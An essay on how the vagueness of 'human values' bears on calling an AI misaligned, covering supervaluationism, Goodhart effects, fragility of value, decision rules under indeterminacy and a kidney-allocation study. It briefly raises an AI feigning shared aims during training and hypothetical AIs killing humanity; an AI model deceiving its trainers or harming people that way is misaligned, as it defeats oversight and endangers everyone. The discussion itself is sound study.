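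In *Unsharpenable Vagueness*, Collins and Varzi (2000) think that any two speakers must also be able, in principle, to adopt the new meaning together and to know that they have both done so. R4 easily meets this condition, so the case against it rests on how people actually use the phrase "human values".

That could change if, by 2100, parents, doctors and voters regularly sacrificed comfort, friendship and even their lives to speed up AI. R4 might then be an admissible reading of the values people hold in 2100, and Z would be borderline for those values. Z would still be a clear miss for the values people hold today. If AI systems had persuaded people to change, they would have made a clear miss look doubtful without improving the outcome. People can guard against this by fixing in advance whose values they mean, and at what date.

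### Worse on every reading

Suppose the critic wins, and there are no clear misses. We may still be able to say that one outcome is worse than another, whichever reading we choose. To show this, we can give each outcome a score on each reading, where 50 or more is a hit:

| Outcome | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| X | 80 | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Y | 95 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
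| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Z scores slightly less than X on R4 because, we can suppose, the AI in Z loses decades to a war against humanity. Z is a hit on R4, so it isn't a clear miss, but it scores lower than X in every column. If an AI could have brought about X and brought about Z instead, it chose the worse outcome on every admissible reading. We can see this without comparing scores across readings.

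Such comparisons don't settle whether Z is worse than W, because Z scores higher on R4. They also require an alternative that the AI could have reached. New readings can overturn them, just as new readings can remove clear misses. For example, on a stricter version of R4, all the food people eat in X might count as energy that could have powered computers, and Z might then score higher than X.

Being worse on every reading is also not enough for misalignment. There is probably a slightly better version of W in which a few more people recover from an illness. W is worse than that version on welfare, wishes and control, and could be worse on R4 too if one of those people went on to improve AI. Yet nobody would call an AI misaligned just for bringing about W. We also need to ask how much worse the outcome is, and whether it is much worse on all the readings or only on some.

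### The claim that vague words are incoherent

All the readings so far have been consistent, but some philosophers think the rules for using vague words contradict each other. In his paper, Dummett first describes an account much like supervaluationism, then abandons it because it makes vagueness look like something we could remove if we took the trouble. Dummett thinks some words would lose their point if we made them precise.

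Colour words are the main example. A row of patches can run from red to blue with no visible difference between neighbours. If we can tell whether a patch is red just by looking, then when two patches look the same, both are red or neither is. Applying this rule along the row, starting from a red patch, would force us to call a plainly blue patch red. Dummett concludes that the rules for "red" are inconsistent, and that people rarely notice because they don't apply the rules far enough.

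This conclusion covers only terms that we apply just by observing, and "accords with human values" isn't one of them. A visitor may see no difference between two worlds but still learn from the records that a million more people died in one of them.

Unger, in *Why There Are No People*, makes a broader argument with an invented word. Someone shows you an oddly shaped object and calls it a "nacknick". Anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but some things that differ from it a great deal are not. A long enough series of minute changes leads from the original object to one of the things that are not nacknicks, so that thing both is and isn't a nacknick. Unger then argues:

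1. "Nacknick" is logically inconsistent.
2. "Person" is like "nacknick" in this respect.
3. If "person" is inconsistent, there are no people.
4. So there are no people.

If this argument works, there are no humans to have values and no critics to raise objections. Unger accepts that the conclusion undermines the statement of the argument, and takes this as a sign that we need to start again with better concepts. Grim, in *What Won't Escape Sorites Arguments*, notes that even philosophers who accept such conclusions have thought it fairly easy to avoid sorites arguments. They might try to restate the verdict on extinction in precise terms, perhaps by counting beating hearts, but "heart" and "beating" look about as vague as "person".

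In *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox*, Eklund accepts that vague words have inconsistent rules but denies that they apply to nothing. Suppose you work in a paint shop and are told to put clearly red paint in the left corner and clearly yellow paint in the right, and to keep any two very similar jars together. If the shop has enough shades of orange, you can't follow all the instructions, but you won't do any better by refusing to sort the jars at all.

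Eklund borrows David Lewis's idea that the terms of a slightly false scientific theory can still refer to whatever comes closest to making the theory true, as long as it comes close enough. In the same way, a vague word can refer to whatever comes closest to satisfying its inconsistent rules. Several candidates may come equally close, in which case "human values" would have several acceptable interpretations, much as it does for a supervaluationist. An outcome that fits none of them would still be a clear miss.

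Eklund also points out that someone can apply a vague word only to clear cases, deny it only of clear non-cases, and say nothing about the rest. This use is consistent whatever the word's rules are, and it is how a careful judge would use "misses human values". Some philosophers deny that vague statements are true but allow that some are fit to assert, as *Vague So Untrue* does. Eklund asks why their explanation of which statements are fit to assert could not also serve as an account of which are true.

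Crispin Wright rejects the idea of inconsistent rules altogether, partly because such rules could not guide anyone in playing a game. Eklund answers that players may also know which rules carry more weight. Wright's later chapter on Dummett, *‘Wang’s Paradox’* (2007), suggests that competent use of words like "looks red" is in a sense unprincipled. If so, speakers may not be following any rules that could conflict. The objection that worries Eklund most is that nearly every word in every language would need these peculiar rules. That seems a good reason to hesitate over incoherentism, but the verdict on extinction doesn't depend on it.

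Some words may still be impossible to make precise in an acceptable way. Collins and Varzi find an example in a two-player game. The first player can take $2 from the table or leave it. Each time a player leaves the money, the banker adds a dollar and the other player gets the same choice. When someone takes the money, the game ends and the other player receives $2 less than the taker. At the hundredth turn there is $101 on the table, and a player who cares only about money should clearly take it. At the first turn, it seems sensible to leave the $2.

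"Should take the money" therefore looks vague. Suppose the players agree that it first applies at turn 50. The player at turn 49 can take $50, or leave it and get $49 when the other player takes $51. So this player should take the money too, and the agreed cut-off was wrong. The same reasoning rules out every cut-off except the first turn.

If "accords with human values" were like this, it would have no admissible readings, so checking every reading would be useless. But Collins and Varzi still treat the hundredth turn as a clear case. We could likewise keep recognising clear misses, though we would need another account of what makes them clear, such as Eklund's.

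### Why readings diverge under strong optimisation

Dummett thinks we get by with "red" because we don't follow its rules very far. A powerful AI could follow the rules for our words about value much further than people ever have. If it searches hard for the outcome that scores best on some measure, it will often find one unlike anything people have experience judging.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco that share the same track for several stations and then separate. Passengers who get off early don't need to know which line they are on, but those who stay on to the end may end up very far apart. A related idea is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted once they optimise for it. In extremal Goodhart, this happens because the highest-scoring options lie in an extreme range where the usual correlation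 between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

A simple model shows how this can happen to two readings of welfare. Let x be how far an AI goes in making life pleasant. Reading A counts only pleasure, so A(x) = x. Reading B also counts what people achieve, which falls faster and faster as x increases, so B(x) = x − x²/20.

| x | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
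| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 |

If people have only lived with x between 0 and 2, they will hardly notice that there are two readings. An AI that can reach x = 40 and optimises for A will push x to 40, and the result will be very good on A and very bad on B. An AI that optimises for B will stop at x = 10.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, cites a result that shows when this can't happen. Suppose A and B never differ by more than ε on any outcome within reach. Let a be the best outcome on A, and b the best on B. Then:

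B(a) ≥ A(a) − ε ≥ A(b) − ε ≥ B(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on how far A and B differ, and the middle step holds because a is the best outcome on A. So an AI that optimises for A loses at most 2ε on B. In the model, ε is 0.2 if x can't go above 2, but 80 if x can reach 40. The guarantee requires the readings to be close on everything the AI could do, and agreement on familiar cases doesn't ensure that.

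Strong optimisation can therefore make borderline outcomes much more common. If A and B are both admissible, x = 40 is a hit on one and a miss on the other. But an AI that successfully optimises for an admissible reading can't cause a clear miss, because its outcome is a hit on that reading. If it instead optimises for something merely similar to an admissible reading, its outcome may be a miss on every admissible reading.

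### How fragile human values are

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. He thinks the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in reliable detail. For example, an AI that got everything right except the value of variety might have people repeat a single good experience for ever.

The fragility of value makes clear misses more common, because it makes each reading hard to satisfy. It might seem to help the critic, since it implies that vague creatures like us have to hit a tiny target. But suppose there are a thousand admissible readings, and only one possible future in a million is a hit on any given reading. Even if no future is a hit on two of them, only one future in a thousand is a hit on any reading, and the other 99.9% are clear misses. Fragility is more of a threat to clear hits, since a future that is ideal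 on one reading may be poor on the next.

AIs don't pick futures at random. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that any small error would lose everything. Someone describing a face in writing may forget to mention nostrils, but most of the faces a machine-learning system has learned to draw still look like faces, despite its mistakes. Grace also thinks that if AI doesn't take over abruptly, people may have time to correct its mistakes, so the outcome depends on whether they can do this faster than AI gains influence.

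One reply to Grace was that an AI might only pretend to share its developers' aims during training. Training would then put no pressure on its real aims, which could differ completely from human values, not just slightly.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that nobody knows how to measure a "small" error. Two descriptions of human values may seem almost the same to us but be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. Rohin Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar, and he expected vision systems with richer data to learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, because we don't know how to check that an AI's concept of value matches ours. That is a reason to worry about relying on the AI's concept, but it doesn't show that the concept would be wrong.

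Reviewing this debate, Turner argues that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so we have to specify what changes and what happens as a result. Suppose two AIs have the same slightly wrong idea of human values. One pursues it as hard as it can, while the other asks permission before doing anything irreversible. The error may be disastrous in the first AI and easy to correct in the second. People who expect different kinds of AI can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile even if they agree about human values.

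Carlsmith separates two claims that often go together:

- People or AIs with slightly different desires and convictions would end up with different values if they reflected on them.
- If two sets of values differ slightly, a future optimised very hard for one will be poor according to the other.

Either could be true without the other. If both are true, you should expect to dislike almost anyone else's ideal future. Carlsmith also warns that the usual example, an AI that wants only paperclips, makes fragility look too obvious, because that goal is not a *slightly* wrong version of human values. The outcome is much less clear for an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. Carlsmith thinks such an AI would probably need to optimise quite hard before it went badly wrong, and would like a more rigorous treatment of when fragility holds.

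This debate does little to support the critic. If Grace is right, clear misses are less likely than Yudkowsky thinks. That would at most make the notion of misalignment less useful, since an AI that killed everyone would still have missed human values.

### Misalignment without "True Values"

Some of these arguments compare an AI's values with the values that people really have. Steiner doubts that there is one correct set of these values. Even complete knowledge of a person's brain may leave more than one acceptable way to model what they want. For instance, we have to decide how to model someone who says they want different things on different days.

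Steiner, in *Goodhart*, therefore tries to define failure by comparing these models with each other. An AI can fail in at least three ways:

- It models people in a way they would object to.
- It resolves a conflict between different models of people in a way they don't like.
- It pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

X is borderline because it hits the target if the target is people's wishes, but misses if the target is their control over their lives. An AI that produced X could still fail by Steiner's standard if it chose the first reading because wishes were easier to satisfy, and people would have objected to that reason. Z fails more simply, since nobody is left to have preferences.

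The phrase "a way they don't like" is also about what people want, so an AI has to model people to find out whether it is modelling them acceptably. Steiner admits that this is self-referential but doesn't think it is a problem. But the definition still has some of the vagueness it was supposed to deal with. People may have no settled view about how an AI should interpret them, and then it can be borderline whether the AI has failed.

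We don't need this machinery to recognize most everyday failures. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. This is a miss on any sensible account of what the trainers wanted. Steiner accepts that in easy cases like this we can talk as though people had one true set of values. In harder cases, Steiner would have an AI aim for any point inside a "fuzzy blob" of values that we could reasonably attribute to people.

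Wentworth thinks there is a more definite target. It may be unclear whether an acorn, a seedling or a stripped log is a tree, but "tree" can still refer to a real pattern in the world. Wentworth compares this pattern to a cluster of data points that has a precise mean (3.55) and variance (2.08), though some points near the edge don't clearly belong to it. In the same way, "human values" could refer to a precise pattern even if many outcomes are hard to classify. Wentworth argues that an AI that aimed at this pattern would be perfectly aligned and could keep improving its picture of the pattern as it learned.

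Steiner replied that there is no unique way to find the pattern. A learner has to choose how abstract its concepts should be, and when data are limited, different choices can produce different categories. Wentworth expects many methods to converge because they all learn from the same universe. As evidence, Wentworth suggests that people isolated long enough to develop their own language would still have a word for trees. This is less convincing for values. Isolated peoples can see similar trees, but it is less obvious that they would agree on how much freedom to give up for comfort.

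We can also use Wentworth's numbers to see how much depends on the dispute. The cluster's standard deviation is about 1.44. Suppose people could reasonably draw its edge anywhere between two and three standard deviations from the mean. Then a point at 4 is clearly inside, a point at 7 is borderline at about 2.4 standard deviations away, and a point at 12 is clearly outside at almost six. If Steiner is right, someone else could model the same data differently and get, say, a mean of 4 and a variance of 3. The point at 12 would still be more than four standard deviations away. The lack of a unique model would cast doubt on whether extinction is clearly outside the cluster only if some reasonable way of modelling people placed it inside or near the edge.

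## Deciding what to do when an outcome is borderline

Human extinction may be well outside the target, but people who build and use AI systems mostly have to choose between outcomes nearer its edge. These outcomes are often on target under some admissible readings and off target under others, and sometimes no further fact or argument would settle the matter. People still have to act, so they need a rule for choosing.

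### Four options and two readings

Suppose a town asks an AI to spend a fund on "the good of the town". On one admissible reading, this means the good of the people who live there now. On another, it means the good of the people who will live there in fifty years. The AI has four options:

- A: build a clinic.
- B: build a flood barrier.
- C: build a small clinic and a low barrier, which is poor value because each has fixed costs.
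- D: sell the town's only reservoir, so that everyone has to leave.

| Option | People now | People in fifty years | Worst score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Several rules could tell the AI what to do:

- Caprice, a rule that Weatherson named and Williams builds on, allows any option that is best on at least one reading. It allows A or B.
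- Maximin requires the option with the highest worst score, which is C.
- Equal weighting requires the option with the highest average. A and B tie, so it allows either.
- Maximality, which the essay *Should you go with your best guess?* describes for people with indeterminate beliefs, prefers one option to another only if it does better on every reading. It allows A, B or C.

Caprice and equal weighting agree here, but only because C scores so low. If C scored 6 on both readings, its average would be the highest and equal weighting would require it. Caprice would still forbid it, because 6 is not the best score on either reading.

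D scores lower than C on both readings, so all four rules exclude it regardless of the exact scores. D is not best on either reading, and its worst score and its average are both lower than C's. The town can therefore rule out selling the reservoir today without deciding whose good the fund is for.

But D is excluded because another option beats it on every reading, and a clear miss is not always beaten in this way. Suppose that a score above zero is a hit, and that the only options are E, which scores −1 on both readings, and F, which scores 10 on one and −50 on the other. E is a clear miss and F is borderline. Maximin and equal weighting still require E, while Caprice and maximality allow it. A developer who wants an AI never to choose a clear miss when something else is available has to add that as a separate rule. The developer may regret adding it, since here it would require F, which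 is far worse than E on the second reading.

### Choosing a reading and keeping to it

Williams develops Caprice with an example about survival. Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. It will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. Alpha knows exactly what the machine will do, and he cares only about what happens to himself. A broker tells him that if he pays $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Otherwise, Alpha can spend the $100 on a last few nights of partying.

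Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100. Surviving adds 100, riches add another 100, and the party adds 10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, he could average the columns. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so investing would be the right choice. But Alpha isn't missing any information about what will happen to him. Williams thinks Alpha therefore has no probabilities to average with. Investing is best on one reading and refusing on the other, so Caprice allows both.

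Caprice would also allow Alpha to refuse every such deal as a fixed policy, however much Omega stood to gain. Williams finds this odd, because if Alpha cares about himself but never gives Omega's interests any weight, he is acting as though Omega were definitely someone else. Always investing would treat Omega as definitely Alpha. Alpha could also invest only when the prize is large enough, but Williams thinks that policy makes sense only for epistemicists or degree theorists. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, the rule for random choice that the members of parliament followed in their weekly votes. With two equally weighted readings, Alpha invests half the time, and the town's AI builds the clinic half the time.

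This leads to trouble when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the contract. Cancelling is worth 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, compared with 100 and −100 for keeping the contract. Which option is better again depends on the reading, so Caprice again seems to allow either. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he ends up with 5 or −95, which is 5 worse on both readings than the 10 or −90 he could have had by turning the broker down at the start. If he chooses at random each time, with even chances, he will invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

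Williams proposes that earlier choices bind later ones, as the parliament's votes did. Investing rules out the reading on which Alpha is not Omega, so Alpha has to keep the contract. In the town, an AI that chose the clinic would have to keep favouring present residents. Otherwise it might half build the clinic, sell it at a loss and start on the barrier.

### Waiting, flipping a coin and compromising

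The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with this. Suppose Alpha can also put off the decision for five minutes and get a few extra dollars, worth 1. He should obviously wait, because he will face the same choice with more money. But he knows he will then choose at random. On the reading where he is Omega, waiting is worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) + 1 = 56, while investing now is worth 100. On the other reading, waiting is worth −94, while refusing now is worth −90. Waiting is not best on either reading, so Caprice seems to forbid it.

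One solution Williams suggests is to evaluate complete plans on each reading instead of single acts. The best plan on each reading begins with waiting, so Alpha should wait. Williams is more attracted to another answer, mind-making. On this view, when Alpha invests, he makes up his mind that he is Omega rather than just acting as if he were, even though he has no grounds for it. Before he chooses, we value his options on each reading by assuming that he will later do what is rational on that reading. Waiting is then worth 101 on one reading and −89 on the other, which makes it the best option on both.

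Neither answer helps someone who wants to let a coin decide. If the broker offers Alpha the same few dollars to flip a coin now, flipping is worth 56 or −94, and Williams's theory forbids it, even though the theory requires Alpha to choose at random. Williams admits that this is puzzling and defends it by pointing out that a person who flips a coin hasn't made up their mind. If the coin comes up for investing, Alpha still has no reason to turn down the bad offer to cancel. For a computer program, the difference between flipping a coin and making up its mind would presumably be whether it stores the result and treats it as binding.

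Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to the whole approach and defends theories on which what you should do now depends on your present state, not on which reading you acted on before. Moss compares being torn between readings with being torn between values that can't readily be compared, and thinks a theory of the second should guide a theory of the first. The comparison has some force, since someone who once chose a career over a family does not seem bound to put careers first for ever. But the broker's second offer is still a problem for anyone who ignores the past, because the money Alpha has already paid is not part of the choice he now faces. Anyone who holds Moss's view has to explain why Alpha shouldn't cancel, or accept that he may.

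Williams's theory forbids C in the town, and Williams also concludes that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, no treatment is best if the patient is dead, and a cheap treatment works moderately well. If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But because the matter is indeterminate, the cheap treatment is second best on both readings, and the doctors may not choose it.

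This is hard to accept in the town example, where C does something for everybody. Whether C misses depends largely on whether the target is the best outcome or one that is good enough. If "the good of the town" requires the best use of the money, C fails on both readings. If it requires a score of at least 3, C is a clear hit, and A and B are borderline. Many targets are of the second kind. For example, patients who want a hospital to keep them safe don't think it has failed whenever it could have been slightly safer. With such a target, the compromise may be the only option that is a hit on every reading.

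### What we ought to do when that is unsettled

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, turns from self-interest to morality. Suppose you said something at a party that sounded like a promise to vote for Mary, and you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. You remember your exact words, but they were ambiguous, and you were a borderline case of being sober enough to make a promise. It is therefore indeterminate whether you promised, and so whether you ought to vote for Mary.

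Williams proposes that you may do anything that is not determinately wrong, so here you may vote for either. Williams argues that if you vote for Fred, a critic who says you broke a promise has to take a side on whether you made one. The critic's choice of side is as groundless as your own decision, so no neutral person can blame you.

This rule is too permissive as it stands. Suppose you promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. It is indeterminate whether bringing the fork would keep the promise, so the rule allows it, but you should obviously bring the spoon. Williams answers that a good person avoids relying on luck. If the fork counts as blue on the reading you settle on, that is luck, like getting excellent coffee from an unreliable machine, because you could just as easily have settled on another reading. If the only alternative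 to the fork is a red knife, you should bring the fork, because the knife would certainly break the promise.

So we should choose a clear hit over a borderline case and a borderline case over a clear miss. An AI that can bring about outcome W, in which people thrive and are in charge, should choose it over X, in which people are content but AI decides everything. If the only alternative to X is Z, in which AI kills everyone, it should choose X. This ranking is also the rule we lacked for choosing between E and F, though it doesn't take into account how bad F may be on its unfavourable reading.

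A degree theorist can get the same ranking by choosing the option that is permissible to the highest degree. Williams thinks this is the most promising approach for anyone who rejects classical logic, but notes that a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty is known to fail. One worry is that the degree theorist's rule ignores how bad an option is on the readings where it is unacceptable. Suppose one option is acceptable on 60 readings out of 100 and a disaster on the other 40, while another is acceptable on 55 and only slightly bad on the rest. The rule picks the first option, even though most people would want the second.

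### Whether an AI can tell that a choice is hard

This assumes that whoever is choosing has noticed that the readings disagree. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't notice this. Wang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two are not equal, which covers the cases Chang describes as parity. The argument applies to agents that pursue several objectives at once, and there are two standard ways of building them.

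One approach is to combine the objectives into a single score. The software that plans a self-driving car's path, for example, adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and the car follows the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by trying out test scenarios, and nobody claims the weights are the right moral trade-off. With a single score, every pair of options is either ranked or tied. The town's AI would give A and B 5 each and report a tie. If the clinic became slightly cheaper and A rose to 5.1, the AI would report that A was better, although the two readings still conflicted as much as before.

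The other way, called Pareto optimisation, is to list every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing something on another. In the town, this would discard D and keep A, B and C. But the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. Wang points out that it could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each does better than the other on one objective.

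Wang sees three problems with agents like these:

- Developers may be certain that no exact set of weights is correct, and the agent needs one anyway.
- People may distrust an agent that never finds a choice difficult, as they would distrust a person like that.
- Training on people's choices can mislead the agent. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over. The record of the choice is the same in each case.

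Wang grants that the argument may not apply directly to large language models, which produce text one piece at a time instead of calculating a score for each option. This is a large exception, because many AI agents are now built on language models. Wang replies that no study has shown that language models can recognise hard choices, and that behaviour alone can't show it. The second claim seems too strong, because we could give a model the small-improvement test, which would at least show whether it treated two options as equal. The test would not show whether the model was uncertain or had just copied how people talk about such choices.

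For agents that do use scores, Wang suggests a remedy that closely resembles supervaluationism. The agent contains many scoring models, whose weights differ slightly but stay within the range people consider permissible. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent chooses it. If they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. In the town, one model would score A highest and another B, and a slight improvement to A would not change that. All the models would rank D last, so the agent could reject D without asking anyone. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and it would be slower and more expensive than using one model. The agent's choice would also depend on who decides which weights are permissible, just as the verdict on an outcome depends on which readings are admissible.

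### Who should settle a hard choice

Wang thinks an AI that has recognised a hard choice can respond in three ways. It can ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or change its own objectives until it prefers one of the options.

In a 2024 chapter that Wang discusses, Chang complains that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices" and argues that AI systems should bring people in when they reach one. On Chang's view, people who face a hard choice can commit themselves to one of the options and so help decide what they will value. A machine that makes the choice without consulting them takes away that opportunity.

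Wang objects that there is often no time. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. But many important choices allow more time. Wang describes research on how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance of a liver, but the longer journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, and the results showed which were worse than another policy in some respect and better in none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This is a good model for borderline outcomes generally, because the computer rules out options that fail on every reading of the target and people choose among those that remain.

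If nobody can be asked, picking arbitrarily is quick and uses few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. But then nobody has taken responsibility for the result. An AI that changed its own objectives might avoid this, if we think AI systems can be responsible for anything. But developers want to be sure that an AI's objectives stay close to theirs, and an AI that can revise its objectives is harder to predict. Wang does not recommend building such an AI yet.

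Williams's mind-making falls between the last two options, since the choice is arbitrary but binding. It may suit Alpha, but it is risky for an AI that makes many choices for other people. Suppose the AI's target has 128 admissible readings, and each borderline choice removes half of the remaining ones. After seven choices, only one reading is left. The AI is now pursuing a precise target that nobody selected, even though each choice was permissible. A second copy of the AI might have ended up with a different target.

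It would be safer for the AI to record each borderline choice, tell the people it works for which reading it relied on, and let them reverse the choice. This gives up some consistency, because someone will occasionally pay for a clinic and then decide on a barrier, as Alpha might pay the broker and then cancel. But a town can recover more easily from a wasted deposit than from an AI that has settled what "the good of the town" means without telling anyone.

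### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models make a choice of this kind. Each question describes two patients who need the same kidney. In one experiment, the patients could differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many family members depended on them. Nine of the 14 questions varied only one of these factors. The other five set factors against each other, so that the younger patient might also be the heavier drinker. The human answers came from an earlier study. Each model answered the full list 60 times, for a total of 840 answers.

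People disagreed far more than the models did. Human answers went to the patient the majority had not chosen 17.31% of the time. For the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 (about two answers in 840) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models mostly agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first, but some differed on dependants, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which preferred patients with fewer of them.

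These percentages do not measure indecision. The 17.31% comes from different people giving different answers, and each of them may have been sure. The models' figures come from asking one system the same question repeatedly, and a single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Another part of the study provides better evidence. Dickerson and colleagues added a way to express indecision, such as flipping a coin, and models rarely used it, unlike people. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though still not in quite the same way as people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

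If hospitals relied on a model to allocate kidneys, its consistency could matter a great deal. Suppose 55% of people would give the kidney to the first of two patients and 45% to the second. A model that always follows the majority would never give a kidney to a patient like the second one. If the case is borderline, nothing about those patients justifies excluding all of them. A fresh lottery for each kidney, weighted by those percentages, would give them a 45% chance. Williams's theory would not help, because the first choice would bind the later ones. Hospitals might prefer the lottery for that reason, or a fixed rule that patients can read and challenge.

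### Drawing the line on the safe side

People can sometimes avoid deciding borderline cases one at a time by rewriting the target in advance. In Williams's example, the bower bird this time wants as many blue objects as possible, and it can have either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. If its score is the number of blue objects, it is indeterminate which option is better. Suppose instead the score is the number of objects of which it is *true* that they are blue. On a theory where borderline statements are neither true nor false, the two borderline objects add nothing to the score, so the bird should take the clearly blue one.

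Developers can similarly write a prohibition that forbids only what is clearly harmful, or one that forbids everything that is not clearly harmless. The second rule resembles what Williams mentions as "moral safety", the idea that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk it. One might extend this idea to outcomes that are only borderline cases of a wrong outcome, though Williams does not defend the extension.

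"Clearly harmless" is itself vague, so a rule that an AI can apply without interpretation needs a number. Suppose an AI runs a factory and must not release a harmful amount of coolant into a river. Up to 40 litres is clearly harmless, more than 60 is clearly harmful, and anything in between is borderline. Any limit from 40 to 60 litres forbids every clearly harmful release, and a limit of 40 also forbids the borderline ones. A cautious developer might choose 35, because "clearly harmless" has no sharp cutoff.

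The cost of caution depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose the factory would otherwise make 1,000 releases a year:

| Size of release | Number | Forbidden by a limit of 60 litres | Forbidden by a limit of 35 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 litres | 900 | no | no |
| 35–40 litres (clearly harmless) | 60 | no | yes |
| 40–60 litres (borderline) | 30 | no | yes |
| Over 60 litres (clearly harmful) | 10 | yes | yes |

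The lower limit blocks 100 releases instead of 10, and 60 of the extra 90 are clearly harmless. If the measurements are perfect, its only benefit is preventing the other 30, which are borderline. But if the gauge can be wrong by 20 litres, a limit of 60 could allow a release of 80, which is clearly harmful, while a limit of 35 allows at most 55. A cautious limit is most useful when measurements are poor, when a mistake can't be undone, or when the AI might benefit from arguing that a doubtful case is harmless. A fixed limit also protects operators from being led past it in small steps, since they don't have to explain what is special about the thirty-fifth litre.

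Such a rule works only if the AI always has some permitted option. The factory can keep its coolant in a tank, and an AI assistant can usually decline a request. But in the voting example, neither voting for Mary nor voting for Fred is clearly right, so a rule that permits only what is clearly right forbids both. Staying at home might break the promise too. Williams rejects theories of what we ought to do that lead to this result, because nobody can follow the advice to "do neither". A hospital with one kidney and two patients has the same difficulty. If it waits until one choice is clearly right, the kidney will spoil and a patient may die.

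Extinction is easier to guard against in this way because it is far from the doubtful cases. A developer could forbid an AI to kill anyone. This would exclude the deaths of eight billion people by an enormous margin, and few useful tasks involve killing. The rule would cause problems in a small number of hard cases, such as an AI that helps doctors decide whether to withdraw life support. The developer could write an exception for those, but would then have to say when withdrawing treatment counts as killing, which also has borderline cases. It may be better to keep the prohibition absolute for large numbers of deaths, where no such exception is needed, and to leave the decision about a single patient to the doctors and the family.
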